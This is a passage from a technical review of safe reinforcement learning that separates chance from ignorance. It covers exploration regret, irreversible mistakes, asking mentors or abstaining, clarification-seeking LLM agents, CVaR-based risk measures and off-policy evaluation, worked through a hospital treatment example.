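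Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, draws one model at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for that model for a while before drawing again. Exploration fades as the posterior concentrates on the true model. A third approach chooses actions for their expected information gain, meaning how much they are likely to change the posterior. Pursuing information gain alone is reckless. If a large enough dose were certain to harm the patient whenever the drug was dangerous, a program that maximized only information gain would choose that dose, because treating one patient would show whether the drug was dangerous.

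*EUBRL* combines reward and ignorance in a weighted average. With E as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty and u as the ratio of E to its maximum, it plans with the reward

(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × E

When u is high, the estimated reward is unreliable, so the program gives it little weight. The regret at each step is the gap between the best expected return from the current state and the expected return of the program's policy from that state. Over a long run of T steps with S states and A actions, *EUBRL*'s total regret grows roughly as √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

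### When a trial can be fatal

This kind of regret is measured from whatever state the program has reached. A program that has wrecked its robot can do no better from there, so it has no further regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticises guarantees of this type for treating such a program as successful. Other guarantees assume that the program can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it regularly. None of these guarantees is reassuring when the first serious mistake would be irreversible.

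In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study programs that, in every computable environment, eventually do as well as possible from their current position. Such a program has to keep testing, because it can't rule out for good that some untried course of action has become the best one. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or the program permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the program's own destruction, the program is either destroyed or becomes unable to cause its destruction, which would be a severe handicap for a capable machine in the real world.

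The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. It also concerns infinite time, so it doesn't predict how long a particular robot will last. But it shows that a designer can't get both safety and eventual optimality in every conceivable environment.

The treatment problem has a milder version of this conflict. If a harm were worth −17 instead of −8, trying the treatment at w = ½ would have a negative expected return even with the stopping rule (the break-even value is about −16). Finding out p in advance would still be worth 5, because the hospital could treat all ten patients if p = 0. So when errors are severe enough, information can still be valuable even though trial and error is too dangerous a way to get it.

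### Asking a mentor

Suppose a program has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Without help or further assumptions, the program can only guess. A mentor could demonstrate the right action, but asking at every step would defeat the purpose of automation.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how rarely a program can ask a mentor for help and still avoid catastrophe. In their model, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. They first show that if the share of steps at which the program asks falls towards zero as runs get longer, then in the worst case the program is almost certain to cause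 a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help in the others. The program never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

Their positive result needs two main assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations:

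|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the program takes action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there. If the program copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between x and x′. The algorithm follows a learned policy most of the time, but it asks the mentor when none of its earlier questions that led to the same action was about a situation close enough to the present one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation.

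In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to MDPs in which the program must also earn reward and nobody resets it. One fatal error can eliminate all later rewards, so their bound on lost reward is about T times the bound on irreversible damage. The damage bound shrinks fast enough that the average loss per step, compared with the mentor, still goes to zero. The share of steps on which the program asks a question also goes to zero, falling as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

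The share of steps with questions falls slowly. Ignoring constants, the formula gives questions on about 3% of steps in a million-step run if n = 1, and on 53% if n = 10. Reaching 1% with n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly improve the bounds.

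These bounds compare the program with its mentor, so a program with a careless mentor can be careless too. In other results, the program can do better than its mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) combines posterior sampling with a subroutine that decides which actions to hand to an adviser. According to Plaut and colleagues, the program approaches optimal reward as long as the adviser avoids unsafe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The proof covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and colleagues designed a program called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking.

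### Abstaining when nobody can help

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with a safe option to abstain. At each step, the program sees a case and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that similar cases bring similar rewards and that acting is beneficial in the most familiar case.

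Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show that the expected loss from this can be infinite if extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and only where earlier results haven't shown that acting is harmful. Otherwise it abstains. The region is larger for longer runs. If the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, average regret goes to zero as the run gets longer. But if every case is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because an algorithm that abstains doesn't learn what acting would have done. As with the mentor, the bound gets much worse with more dimensions.

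A hospital can also leave cases undecided when it draws up treatment rules from existing records. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) credits a treatment rule with the value of a random guess plus a small bonus for each uncertain case it leaves undecided. Regret measured with the bonus falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ordinary regret is only guaranteed to fall as 1/√n, so the faster rate depends on someone else handling the undecided cases reasonably well.

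### A driving agent that asks for advice

Doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses expert advice instead while a program learns to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. The program asks for advice when its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recent values. It then follows the expert for several steps, so that it sees whole manoeuvres, and can't ask again for several more, so that it doesn't come to rely on help. The expert, a rule-based controller with full information about the other vehicles, is available only during training.

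| Share of successful crossings | Dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67% | 55% |
| Advice for up to 25% of training | 69% | 58% |
| Advice for up to 50% of training | 74% | 61% |
| Advice for up to 75% of training | 64% | 47% |

The best setting gained about six percentage points, not much more than the variation between training runs. Too much advice made the program perform worse than no advice did. Asking for advice one step at a time, with a 50% budget, made little difference.

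During training, both chance and ignorance led the program to ask an expert for advice. Asking was reasonable even though advice can't remove chance, because an expert can still show how to drive through a junction with a blocked view. After training, the program used only its estimate of chance, and braked to a stop when that estimate was unusually high. This raised the success rate in dense traffic only from 74% to 76%.

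### Language-model agents

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction between chance and ignorance breaks down in conversation. In their example, a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. More training data wouldn't reveal which country the user means, so the uncertainty looks irreducible. It becomes reducible if the chatbot can ask the user, but remains irreducible if the user doesn't know either.

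The objection is sound against any label that ignores what the program can do. It has less force if the designer includes asking among the actions, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The user's intention is then one more unknown, and a question is an action that may reveal it, with some penalty. The agent needs to consider which action would reduce which uncertainty. It should ask the user about an ambiguous request and search for a missing fact. If neither would help and the next step is hard to undo, it should hand the decision to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that asks about dates and budget and queries a database before it makes a reservation.

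*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tests whether agents can tell an ambiguous request from a difficult task. Matsnev prompted agents to rate, at each step, their confidence in their next action and their uncertainty about what the user wants. If that uncertainty is at least 0.5, the agent asks the user for clarification. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a simulated shop and household, then tested GPT-5.1 and four other models, which stronger models have since overtaken.

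The average F1 score on the household tasks was 0.68, 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence. F1 combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of ambiguous tasks that the agent caught. When half the tasks are ambiguous, an agent that always asks scores 0.67, so accuracy is more informative here. The models classified about 68% of the household tasks correctly, but only 49% of the shopping tasks, no better than guessing. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the ambiguous shopping requests. Separating the two uncertainties helped, but the agents often failed to notice missing information.

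Agents also have trouble noticing that they are about to fail. Oh and colleagues used three common uncertainty measures to predict failures in simulated customer service. The measures scored between 0.47 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

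Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps has a 35% chance of getting all ten right if its errors are independent, but up to a 90% chance if they all have the same cause. Harms cluster in the same way in the UNKNOWN version.

### What asking costs

Waiting for an answer can reduce expected return by more than the answer adds. Suppose the hospital could find out p, but only by leaving some of the ten patients untreated while it waits. If two go untreated, its expected return is 4, which is better than the 3.66 from starting at once. If three go untreated, its expected return is 3.5, and it should start at once. Slow feedback also lowers the expected return from trying. If results arrive only after each group of five patients, the stopping rule has an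 expected return of 3.01.

Advisers make mistakes too. Suppose an expert says whether the treatment is dangerous and is right 75% of the time. After a warning, w is 75%, still below the 79% at which the treatment stops being worth trying. The hospital should therefore start treatment regardless of what the expert says, so the advice is worth nothing. Advice from an expert who is right 90% of the time adds about 0.7.

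Liaw and Plaut point out that human supervision may become impractical as the number of AI systems grows. A thousand programs that each ask for help on 3% of a million steps would produce 30 million questions. An adviser who rushes through them may become too inaccurate for the advice to help. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that users will lose interest if a chatbot asks too many questions. Even reporting uncertainty may reduce task success. In Matsnev's tests, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with one confidence number to 27.0% with the full method, though some of that drop could be noise.

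Overconfidence is harder to fix because it stops the agent from asking. For a hospital that can stop after a harm, finding out p in advance is worth 2.68w if w is below 79%. At w = 50% that is 1.34, so a test that costs 1 is worth buying. A hospital that wrongly believes w is 5% would value the same test at 0.13 and decline it. In Matsnev's tests of GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and confidence was consistently too high. Until such estimates improve, a designer can require the agent to ask before any irreversible action, regardless of its stated confidence.

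## Guarding against chance and ignorance together

Even an agent that asks good questions often has to act before it gets the answers. A hospital that starts treating patients without knowing p faces chance and ignorance in the same programme. Planning by CVaR with one estimated model guards only against chance, while a robust MDP guards only against ignorance because it compares expected returns. Researchers have guarded against both in three main ways, which differ in whether they give a bad result more weight when ignorance caused it.

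### Merged, composite and worst-model risk

Let G be the total return and M the unknown true model.

- Merged risk is ρ(G). One risk measure applies to the total return, whose distribution mixes chance and ignorance.
- Composite risk is ρ₂(ρ₁(G | M)). The measure ρ₁ summarises chance within each model, and ρ₂ then summarises those results across models.
- Worst-model risk is the lowest ρ₁(G | M) in a set of plausible models.

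Merged risk and composite risk both need a probability for each model. Merged risk treats a harm as equally bad whether bad luck or a wrong model led to it, while composite risk lets a designer be more or less averse to ignorance than to chance. Worst-model risk suits a designer who can't defend any probabilities for the models, but it doesn't account for how unlikely the worst model is.

If the hospital treats all ten patients regardless of results and uses CVaR at 10% throughout, the values are:

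| Criterion | KNOWN | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models' CVaRs | −12.8 | −7.6 |
| Merged risk | −12.8 | −20.4 |
| Composite risk | −12.8 | −25.2 |
| Worst-model risk | −12.8 | −25.2 |

The return is always 10 if p = 0, and its CVaR is −25.2 if p = 0.2. Composite and worst-model risk are equal because the dangerous model, p = 0.2, has a probability of ½ and so makes up the whole worst tenth of models. If its probability were 1%, merged risk would be 8.4 and composite risk 6.5, but worst-model risk would still be −25.2.

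Averaging the models' CVaRs makes the UNKNOWN version look safer than the KNOWN version, although large numbers of harms are more likely in the UNKNOWN version. The CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the average CVaR of its parts, so averaging can only understate the merged risk.

### Merged risk in a Bayes-adaptive MDP

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) maximise the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the posterior. Their motivating example is a taxi service that doesn't know the day's traffic conditions and can't predict the traffic lights. Either can make the passenger late, and the worst journeys combine heavy traffic with a run of red lights.

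They show that merged CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can make bad models more likely and also make bad luck more likely within each model. The adversary has one budget for both. For every model and every run,

δ(M) × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … ≤ 1/α

where δ(M) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the prior probability of M, and each ξ is the factor by which it multiplies the probability of one transition. In the treatment problem with α = 10%, the budget is 10. The adversary spends a factor of 2 on raising the probability of p = 0.2 from ½ to 1. That leaves a factor of 5 for bad luck, enough to select the worst fifth of outcomes under p = 0.2. Their average is −20.4.

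To find a policy, Rigter and colleagues turn this into a game by adding the risk level to the state, as Chow and colleagues did for a known model. The adversary moves after each action, and a large distortion now leaves it less room to distort later. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

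They tested it on two problems. In a betting game, a player starts with 10 units and can bet in six rounds without knowing the chance of winning. In a navigation problem, a car chooses between roads with unknown travel times. The table gives the CVaR that each planner achieved at the level it was aiming for, over 2,000 runs. (The expected-return planner had no such level.)

| Planner | Betting, 3% | Betting, 20% | Navigation, 3% | Navigation, 20% |
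|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse tree search | 10.0 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 27.8 |
| Policy gradient | 2.9 | 19.9 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| CVaR with the averaged model | 0 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Expected return | 0 | 17.1 | 5.6 | 21.5 |

Tree search was the most reliable of the four, but policy gradient slightly beat it in navigation at 3%. The three risk-averse planners' scores for betting at 20% are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard error of about 1. Rigter and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods because nobody had designed one for this problem.

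The averaged model fails at 3% because it underestimates the chance of losing every round. Under the prior, the player wins 91% of rounds on average, but a few versions of the game are almost unwinnable, so the true chance of losing all six rounds is about 1.9%. A planner that uses the 91% average in every round puts that chance below one in a million and bets too much. Tree search hardly bet at all and kept its 10 units.

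Hau and colleagues note that the method extends Chow and colleagues' recursion to the Bayesian setting without proof. That recursion can choose the wrong policy. The simulated scores are still valid, because they come from the returns the policies actually earned. In small problems, a designer can avoid the flaw by adding the reward accumulated so far to the Bayes-adaptive state.

### Merged risk with neural networks

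Tree search over posteriors doesn't scale to complex robots. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) instead uses an ensemble of neural networks for offline learning, where a program has a fixed set of records and can't experiment. A program that maximises expected return in a learned model tends to exploit the model's errors in situations that the records don't cover.

Their method, 1R2R, draws several possible next states from the ensemble and generates training data from those with the lowest estimated values. The possible next states differ widely where the world is noisy and also where the networks disagree, so the policy learns to avoid both. Suppose that chance spreads the next state with standard deviation σ_A, that the networks' average predictions differ with standard deviation σ_E, that both spreads are normal, and that value changes by K per unit of the state.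 Then

CVaR at 10% = average value − 1.755 × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

Only the total variance matters, so ignorance counts for less when the variance from chance is already large. Raising σ_E from 0 to 1 increases the square root of the total variance by 1 if σ_A = 0, but by only 0.16 if σ_A = 3.

1R2R also treats the true model as if it changed at every step, because it keeps the posterior fixed and draws from the mixture of models each time. In the treatment problem it would use p = 0.1 for every patient in both versions, so it would treat the two versions the same. It partly compensates by applying CVaR at every step, which is a very cautious objective.

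### Different attitudes to chance and ignorance

In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022) define composite risk and prove that it is coherent if both of its component measures are coherent. Their program trains four networks, each on a random third of the data, to predict the whole distribution of returns. For each action, it calculates the CVaR of each network's distribution and then the CVaR of those four numbers, giving less weight to networks whose predictions are far from the rest.

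They tested it on a simulated five-lane motorway with ten other vehicles. These are averages over 20 runs of 100,000 steps:

| Program | Crashes | Mean return | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite CVaR | 341 | 27.4 | 24.2 |
| Additive CVaR | 646 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| Same ensemble, indifferent to risk | 617 | 26.6 | 20.9 |

Composite CVaR nearly halved the number of crashes, but additive CVaR is a weak baseline. Eriksson and colleagues prove that their version of it just averages the models' CVaRs, the calculation that gives −7.6 in the treatment problem. The experiment is good evidence for guarding against ignorance, but it doesn't show that ignorance needs its own risk measure, because no program in it used merged CVaR. In another test, Eriksson and colleagues used merged risk as the standard, judging composite risk by how close it came to the CVaR of a mixture of 100 normal distributions.

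Some designers want opposite attitudes to the two uncertainties. Vlastelica, Blases and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, describe a planner that seeks out ignorance and avoids chance. It simulates many sequences of actions with an ensemble and picks the one with the lowest score:

expected cost + w_A Σ (spread from chance) − w_E Σ (disagreement between networks) + safety penalty

The sums run over the planned steps, and the designer sets the weights w_A and w_E. The safety penalty applies when the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit.

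In one test, an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges, and random gusts of wind sweep the shortest one. A bonus for disagreement made the agent explore much more of the map. Separating chance from ignorance matters here because a bonus for total uncertainty would keep drawing the agent back to the windy bridge, where the gusts never become predictable. With a well-trained model, the penalty for chance raised the success rate from 58% to as much as 96%. Too large a penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly.

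The baseline in these tests minimised expected cost, with no penalty for either kind of uncertainty. The results therefore show that penalising variability helps, but not whether a penalty on total uncertainty would have done as well. In two of the four environments, the planner used a noisy copy of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so there was little ignorance to separate from chance. Vlastelica and colleagues deliberately combine the two in the safety penalty, where they write that separation is "neither required nor desirable".

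A bonus for choosing options about which little is known makes sense in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. In a hospital, it would make a drug more attractive because nobody had tested it. The hospital could still use such a bonus to decide which records to request.

A program can also respond to ignorance by changing what it does, instead of giving the ignorance a different weight. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* includes a version of its method in which the program can request help from its expert when its networks' estimates of the CVaR of its actions differ.

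### The worst plausible model

In October 2026, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, combined CVaR with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that the data leave plausible. A distribution belongs to the set if it makes the data at least a certain fraction as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. They used a fraction of 15% in their driving test. After k observations of a road section without a crash, the highest plausible crash probability is then

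1 − 0.15^(1/k)

This is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The designer sets α separately. The agent chooses a policy and a threshold z to maximise

z − (1/α) × max over models in the set of E[max(z − G, 0)]

This is the usual formula for CVaR, except that the expected shortfall comes from the worst model. Because the same z applies to every model, the score cannot exceed the lowest CVaR of any model in the set.

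In the driving test, a car must reach a goal on a grid. The short route takes 8 steps but crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the car crashes in about 27% of drives. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route has the higher mean return, 20.4 against 14, but its CVaR at 10% is about −12.

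Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that plan from a fixed dataset with between 1 and 50 observations of each hazardous cell, using 150 random datasets of each size. The agent that maximised expected return crashed in 27% of drives. The agent that maximised CVaR but treated the observed crash frequencies as the true probabilities drove into the hazard whenever its dataset contained no crash there, because it estimated the risk as zero. The chance that three given cells have no recorded crash is 73% after one observation of each and 8% after eight of each. The agent with credal sets never crashed at any dataset size.

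A raw crash frequency of zero is a weak baseline, though. A Bayesian agent that initially treated every crash probability as equally likely would estimate the risk at 10% per cell after eight observations without a crash. That is 27% for the short route, so an agent that maximised merged CVaR would take the detour too. Löhr and colleagues didn't test such an agent, so their experiment shows that ignoring ignorance is dangerous, but not that planning for a worst case handles ignorance better than using a probability.

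The credal agent also needs plenty of data about the safe cells. Even with 1,000 crash-free observations of each one, it had to allow for a crash probability of up to 4.6% on the detour, because each cell's small worst-case probability adds up over 25 cells. If the cells shared one unknown crash probability, pooling the 25,000 observations would reduce the worst case for the whole detour to about 0.2%.

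Löhr and colleagues also simulated a triage decision in which sending home a patient with sepsis is assigned a cost of 20. The training data contained only six patients with an unusual form of sepsis. Compared with minimising expected cost, their method reduced the average cost of the worst tenth of cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. CVaR with a single estimated distribution also improved the worst cases, but at about three times the mean cost, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 patients who had the unusual form, the methods performed much more similarly.

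Adding a risk measure to the worst case is most useful when a policy will run only a few times. Rigter (2022) argues in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that worst-case expected return is the natural objective for a policy that runs many times, because chance then averages out. In the treatment problem, the worst model has a mean of −0.6 per patient, and its CVaR per patient is −2.5 for ten patients but about −0.8 for 1,000.

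### How stopping changes the mean and CVaR

All these values for the treatment assume that the hospital ignores its results. Letting it stop changes the comparison between the two versions (CVaR is at 10%):

| Plan | KNOWN: mean | KNOWN: CVaR | UNKNOWN: mean | UNKNOWN: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat all ten regardless of results | 2 | −12.8 | 2 | −20.4 |
| Treat until the first harm | 1.30 | −7 | 3.66 | −7 |
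| Find out p, then maximise the mean | 2 | −12.8 | 5 | 0 |

With the stopping rule, the worst possible total is −7, which happens when the first patient suffers harm. This has a probability of exactly 10% in both versions, so CVaR is −7 in both. In the KNOWN version, stopping improves CVaR by 5.8 but lowers the mean by 0.70. In the UNKNOWN version, stopping improves both.

A hospital that cared only about CVaR at 10% would still treat nobody, but one that also values the mean can prefer the UNKNOWN version. If it gives the mean 70% of the weight and CVaR 30%, treating until the first harm scores 0.46 in the UNKNOWN version. In the KNOWN version, no plan that treats anyone can have a mean above 2 or a CVaR above −5.2, so none can score more than −0.16. The hospital therefore accepts the unknown risk and refuses the known one, whereas most of Ellsberg's subjects did the opposite. Ignorance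 is less threatening than chance if the hospital can survive the first bad result and learns of the danger from it.

The stopping rule's composite and worst-model CVaR are also −7 in the UNKNOWN version, so here the ability to stop matters more than how the designer combines the uncertainties. This depends on quick feedback. If results arrive only after each group of five patients, merged CVaR in the UNKNOWN version falls to −14.0.

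### Whether separation improves results

A clean test would compare two programs that use the same data and models and differ only in whether they treat chance and ignorance separately. Most published comparisons also change something else.

The offline experiments of Rigter and colleagues come fairly close. They compared 1R2R with two earlier methods, ORAAC and CODAC, which use one technique to avoid unfamiliar actions and another to avoid chance. They also tested 1R2R with a single network, which leaves it averse only to chance. These are the CVaR scores at 10% on a currency-trading task and a simulated HIV treatment:

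| Method | Currency | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R (merged) | 64.0 | 53.9 |
| CODAC (separate) | 67.6 | 26.7 |
| ORAAC (separate) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1R2R with one network (chance only) | 61.3 | 47.3 |

On simulated robots pushed by random forces, 1R2R had a higher CVaR than CODAC on 9 of 12 datasets. It did badly on some datasets that mixed average and expert behaviour. On one of these, it scored 10.8, while a risk-neutral method scored 60.2.

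Merging therefore did at least as well as separation in most of these tests, but the reason isn't clear. 1R2R learns a model of the environment and its two rivals don't, which could explain much of the gap. Rigter and colleagues also tuned 1R2R by its performance in live trials, which a real offline learner wouldn't have access to. Given how much the HIV results varied between training runs, the single-network scores suggest that guarding against ignorance added little on these two tasks. Rigter and colleagues suggest separate risk measures might do better if the estimates of the two uncertainties are poorly calibrated.

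Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, trained programs to decide how long buses should wait at stops to avoid bunching. The original design used disagreement between critics as a signal of ignorance and the size of the networks' weights to allow for noise. In all three training runs, the full method earned less reward than a version without the weight term. Training the critics towards the average of ten predictions instead of the lowest did help, and it made their estimates less pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a claim to have identified the two uncertainties. The weight term may have been a bad measure of noise, so the result is stronger evidence against this method than against separating the two uncertainties in general.

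*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the variance that a program should avoid. Both reduced the variance of returns by 40–50% in a navigation task, with similar mean returns. In a manufacturing case where sensor noise dominated, the estimator that tracks fluctuations in the learning target did better. The paper suggests that the other may be better when data are sparse. If so, the choice of estimator would depend on the source of the uncertainty, even when the objective has only one penalty.

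These experiments support guarding against ignorance much more strongly than they support giving it a separate weight. Merged risk is a sensible default if the designer can defend the probabilities assigned to the models, because it has only one parameter to set and doesn't depend on labelling each uncertainty correctly. If nobody can defend them, worst-model risk is safer, as long as there are enough data to keep the set of models small.

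A planner can merge chance and ignorance in its objective while keeping them separate in its model. A Bayes-adaptive planner with merged CVaR still keeps a posterior over p, so it can learn from the first harm.

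## Testing a policy before relying on it

All the results for the treatment programme so far, such as the CVaR of −7 with the stopping rule, come from a model. Patients get that protection only if the model is accurate enough, so the policy needs testing. But severe harms are usually rare, so they may never occur during the test.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each run causes harm with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

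1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without harm. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the policy would complete that many runs without harm less than 5% of the time. If one run does cause harm, the test needs about 4,700 runs in total.

After ten uses of the treatment without harm, the exact upper bound on p is 0.26, so these results alone do not rule out p = 0.2. (The 3/n rule, which is less accurate for small n, gives 0.3.) A treatment with p = 0.2 would harm nobody in ten uses about 11% of the time, and ruling out that value would take 14 uses without harm. In the UNKNOWN version, the hospital can conclude more from the same ten patients because it starts out believing that p is either 0 or 0.2. The probability that p = 0.2 falls from 50% to 9.7%, but this figure depends on the assumption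 that no other value is possible.

Requiring zero harm in testing also rejects many good policies. Suppose the limit is one harmful run in 1,000. A policy that averages one in 3,000 is three times as safe as required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without harm.

The bound also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble later use. If a hazard depends on how a hospital's staff enter doses, 3,000 patients at one hospital count as a single trial of that hazard.

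### Why tails need more data than means

CVaR at 10% depends mainly on the worst tenth of runs, so most of the data say little about it. Suppose the hospital simulates the plan to treat ten patients regardless of results, with p = 0.1. To estimate each measure with a standard error of 1, it needs this many simulated programmes:

| Measure | Programmes needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 58 |
| CVaR at 10% | 708 |
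| CVaR at 1% | 1,357 |

Small samples also make CVaR look better than it is. With ten programmes, the estimate of CVaR at 10% is the worst of the ten results. This estimate averages −10.9, while the true CVaR is −12.8.

Learning a good policy takes more data than scoring one. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study nested CVaR with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. With S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, they prove that the following number of samples is enough, ignoring constants and logarithms:

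SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ α² ε²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. For expected return, the number of samples required grows with the third power of the horizon and doesn't depend on α. For nested CVaR, the number known to suffice grows with the fourth power of the horizon and with 1/α², so reducing α from 10% to 1% multiplies it by 100. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove that no method can avoid the 1/α² factor in the hardest problems.

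The entropic measure can be harder still, because exp(−βG) gives enormous weight to very bad runs, which a small sample may not contain. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, prove that the number of samples needed for the hardest problems grows exponentially with β times the effective horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the exponential factor in their lower bound is about 2.7 for an effective horizon of ten steps and about 22,000 for 100 steps.

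For the pure worst case, Deng and colleagues find that the number of samples must grow in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability. Designers rarely know that probability. Mortensen and Talebi show that if it can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of samples is enough, because a program can't distinguish an impossible event from one too rare to have occurred yet.

These are worst-case results, and many problems need far less data. But a hospital doesn't have a simulator that can sample every action on request.

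### Judging a policy from past records

A hospital can't try an untested policy on thousands of patients, so researchers estimate its value from records of what doctors did. This is off-policy evaluation. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the basic method, importance weighting. Each patient's record gets the weight

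w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

where the product runs over all decisions in the record, and each factor is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability of it. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × G over all records. Records in which the doctors acted as the new policy would have acted therefore count for more.

On average, this gives the right answer if the doctors sometimes took each action that the new policy would take, and if the records contain everything that affected both their choices and the results. It is least reliable for actions that doctors rarely took. If they chose an action 1% of the time and the new policy always chooses it, each matching record has a weight of 100, so one patient's good or bad luck can shift the estimate a lot. If they never chose it, the records contain no direct evidence about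 it.

Long sequences make this much worse. Gottesman and colleagues use records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors made an average of 13 decisions per patient, each among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. If each decision independently had a 50% chance of matching a fixed policy's recommendation, only about two patients' records would match the policy at all 13 decisions.

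The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many equally weighted records would be as informative as the weighted ones. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, warn that the weights can concentrate on a few patients over a whole stay, which makes the effective sample size small. In their method, a language model proposes doses that doctors would be likely to give, and a critic chooses among them. Keeping the policy close to practice makes it easier to evaluate but limits how much it can improve on practice.

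Other estimators reduce the variance by using a model to predict returns, but the model's errors carry over into their estimates. In the sepsis data, survival earned 100 and death −100, and returns were discounted, so a value of 50 would mean that nobody died. Yet the model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70. Translating an estimated value into deaths is a quick check that needs no statistics.

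### When treatment follows severity

Suppose the treatment is harmless, but doctors reserve it for the frailest patients, 20% of whom suffer the same harm from their illness. The hospital would then estimate p = 0.2 from its records, when the true value is 0. More such records would make the hospital more confident in the wrong number. This is confounding, and importance weights can correct it only if the records include frailty.

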